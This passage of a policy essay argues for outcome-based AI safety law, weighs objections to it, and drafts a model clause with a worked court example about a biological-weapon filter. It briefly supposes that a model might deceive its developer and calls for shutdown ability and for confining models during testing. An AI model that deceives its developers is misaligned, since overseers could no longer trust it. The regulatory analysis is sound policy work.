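Most of the assumptions have held up, but governments have not followed the advice to combine principles with close oversight. A principle without that oversight leaves companies to regulate themselves. American states have enacted rules on paperwork without a principle about the level of risk. The European Union has a principle, but the AI Office still learns of some incidents from the press.

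An outcome-based mandate depends most on the assumption that judging safety is easier than writing rules for it, and that assumption is also the least certain. Checking a safety case for an offshore platform is easier than designing the platform, but only because HSE knows what a good safety case looks like. A new AI regulator may not know this. If it can't judge safety cases, a few crude rules would protect people better than a principle it applies badly.

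The paper lists three circumstances that would favour rules: adequate safety measures exist and officials can specify them, people outside the companies can improve on those measures, and legal certainty is an important aim. Some parts of AI safety now meet the first condition. A legislature can require developers to isolate models during cyberattack tests, keep the ability to shut them down and report incidents within three days, but it can't yet write an adequate rule for judging whether a model would deceive its developer. American nuclear regulation began with concrete rules from in-house experts and became more principle-based later, so regulation can also work when it starts with rules.

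### Objections

Schoenbrod would object that a legislature able to write an interim standard could write the permanent one. He has a point about cost and risk, so the statute should settle how to weigh them. But an interim standard needs only a few crude requirements, such as a test and a waiting period. A permanent one has to change with the technology, and Congress has usually been slow to correct the details it writes into statutes. As a compromise, Maine lets its legislature review an agency's most important rules before they take effect, so elected members can reject them without having to write them.

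The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raises a harder objection. It argues that members of Congress gain from unrealistic goals because they can take credit for the goal, then protect voters from the agency that tries to enforce it. In 2008, after a train crash in California killed 25 people, Congress ordered railways to install automatic braking controls. Federal estimates had put the cost at $10–13 billion over twenty years and the safety benefits at less than $1 billion. When the railways resisted, Congress extended the deadline from 2015 to 2018, and then to 2020. On this view, Congress would resist an honest decision about AI risk because that decision would make the costs visible. The objection is a good prediction of how Congress will behave, but it is also a reason to put the decision in the statute, where reversing it requires a public vote.

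Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, doubt that regulators can set detailed rules or reliable outcomes for AI. They point out that banning race as a variable would not stop a program from discriminating through postcodes. They prefer management-based regulation, which requires a firm to identify its risks, plan how to control them, check whether the plan works and correct it. The firm breaks the law if it fails to do this work, whereas under an outcome-based mandate it breaks the law by running too much risk. They compare this approach to a leash, which allows more movement than a fixed guardrail but needs a person to hold it. Regulators would be stricter with firms that have bad records, perhaps by requiring approval of their plans.

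Coglianese and Crum cite two studies, which found less toxic pollution in American states that required factories to plan for preventing it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after regulators required food companies to plan for hazards. This evidence is encouraging, but AI catastrophes, unlike foodborne illnesses, are too rare to study this way. The state AI laws are already largely management-based, and they show the main weakness of that approach, which is that a company can follow a plan that permits too much risk. Coglianese and Crum accept that targeted rules can supplement the plans. A sensible law would require companies to plan and give someone the power to reject a bad plan.

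The last objection is that detailed statutes are safer when the regulator is weak or hostile. Mugdan and Adler thought Congress wrote the 1984 waste law in such detail because it had come to believe the EPA was unable or unwilling to do its job. Many provisions took effect without any action by the agency. For example, new landfills needed two liners and a system to collect contaminated water. But the law still depended on the EPA for enforcement. A business could store waste without a permit for 90, 180 or 270 days, depending on its size and distance from a disposal site. Inspectors could not easily prove that a business had exceeded its limit if it had not dated its drums, and the EPA treated missing dates as a minor violation. Landfills could also seek exemptions, and the agency's regional offices had lacked the expertise to review similar requests thoroughly.

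Detail therefore protects the public against an agency that refuses to write rules, but much less against one that refuses to enforce them. The remedy for lax enforcement is to let others sue. A hostile regulator may also be too aggressive. According to ARI, the Trump administration has regularly prevented the release of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. The emergency order ARI proposes would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, whereas a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last up to 45 days.

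### A model clause and a missed deadline

The following clause combines these conditions. A "covered developer" could be one that meets ARI's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations for a model and $100 million a year in training spending. Schedule 1 would list the dangers to test for, and Schedule 2 would assign testers to each developer for a fixed fee.

(a) From the date of enactment, a covered developer shall reduce the risk that its models contribute to a catastrophe. It shall take and pay for every precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk removed. A model's expected benefits do not excuse failing to take such a precaution.

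(b) Within 18 months of enactment, the Administrator shall issue safety regulations for covered developers. The regulations shall, at a minimum, require tests for the dangers in Schedule 1, safeguards for models that present those dangers, and confinement of models during training and testing.

(c) If no regulations under (b) are in force after that date, a covered developer may not release a new model, or use it internally except for testing, until 60 days after publishing the reports of the testers that Schedule 2 assigns to it.

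(d) A covered developer shall give the Administrator and its assigned testers access to its models, test results and records of incidents.

(e) Covered developers shall pay fees totalling $100 million a year, in proportion to their spending on training. The Administrator may spend the fees on staff and testing without a further appropriation, and may set salaries.

(f) The Administrator or a state attorney general may ask a court to order compliance. In a case under (a), the developer must prove that the cost of a precaution is grossly disproportionate. A developer that disobeys an order, or breaches (c) or (d), is liable to a penalty of up to 3 per cent of its annual turnover.

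(g) The power in (b) ends ten years after enactment unless Congress renews it. Existing regulations remain in force, but (c) then applies to every new model.

Suppose the clause becomes law on 1 March 2027, so the regulations are due by 1 September 2028. The Administrator publishes a draft, receives thousands of comments and misses the deadline. On 2 October a developer finishes a new model. Without (c), it could release the model that day, with only the general duty to protect the public. Under (c), the two assigned testers examine the model for six weeks, and the developer publishes their reports on 13 November. It cannot release the model before 12 January 2029.

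One tester finds that the model's safeguards stop 90% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon. A second filter would stop 98% and cost $20 million over the model's three-year life. The developer refuses to add it, so a state attorney general sues in December and asks the court to block the release until it decides the case.

The court hears an estimate that the filter would cut the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000. If such an attack would cost $50 billion, the filter is worth $4 million a year, or $12 million over three years. Its cost is about 1.7 times its benefit, which is not a gross disproportion, so the court orders the developer to install it. If the developer could prove that both risks were ten times smaller, the cost would be nearly 17 times the benefit, and the developer would probably win. Because the developer bears the burden of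 proof, the uncertainty in these estimates counts against it.

Every developer now faces a delay of more than three months for each new model, which gives the industry a reason to help the Administrator finish the regulations. The testers cannot veto a release, so the clause does not give private bodies the power to make binding decisions. Schedule 2 could still go out of date if a tester closed or was bought by a developer.

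A hostile Administrator could try to avoid the fallback by issuing, on time, a one-page regulation that only required developers to publish a plan. A court could strike it down for omitting the tests, safeguards and confinement that (b) requires. No regulations would then be in force, so (c) would apply at once. A weak regulation that covered all three subjects would be harder to challenge in court. The attorney general could still sue under (a), but would have no reports from assigned testers as evidence.
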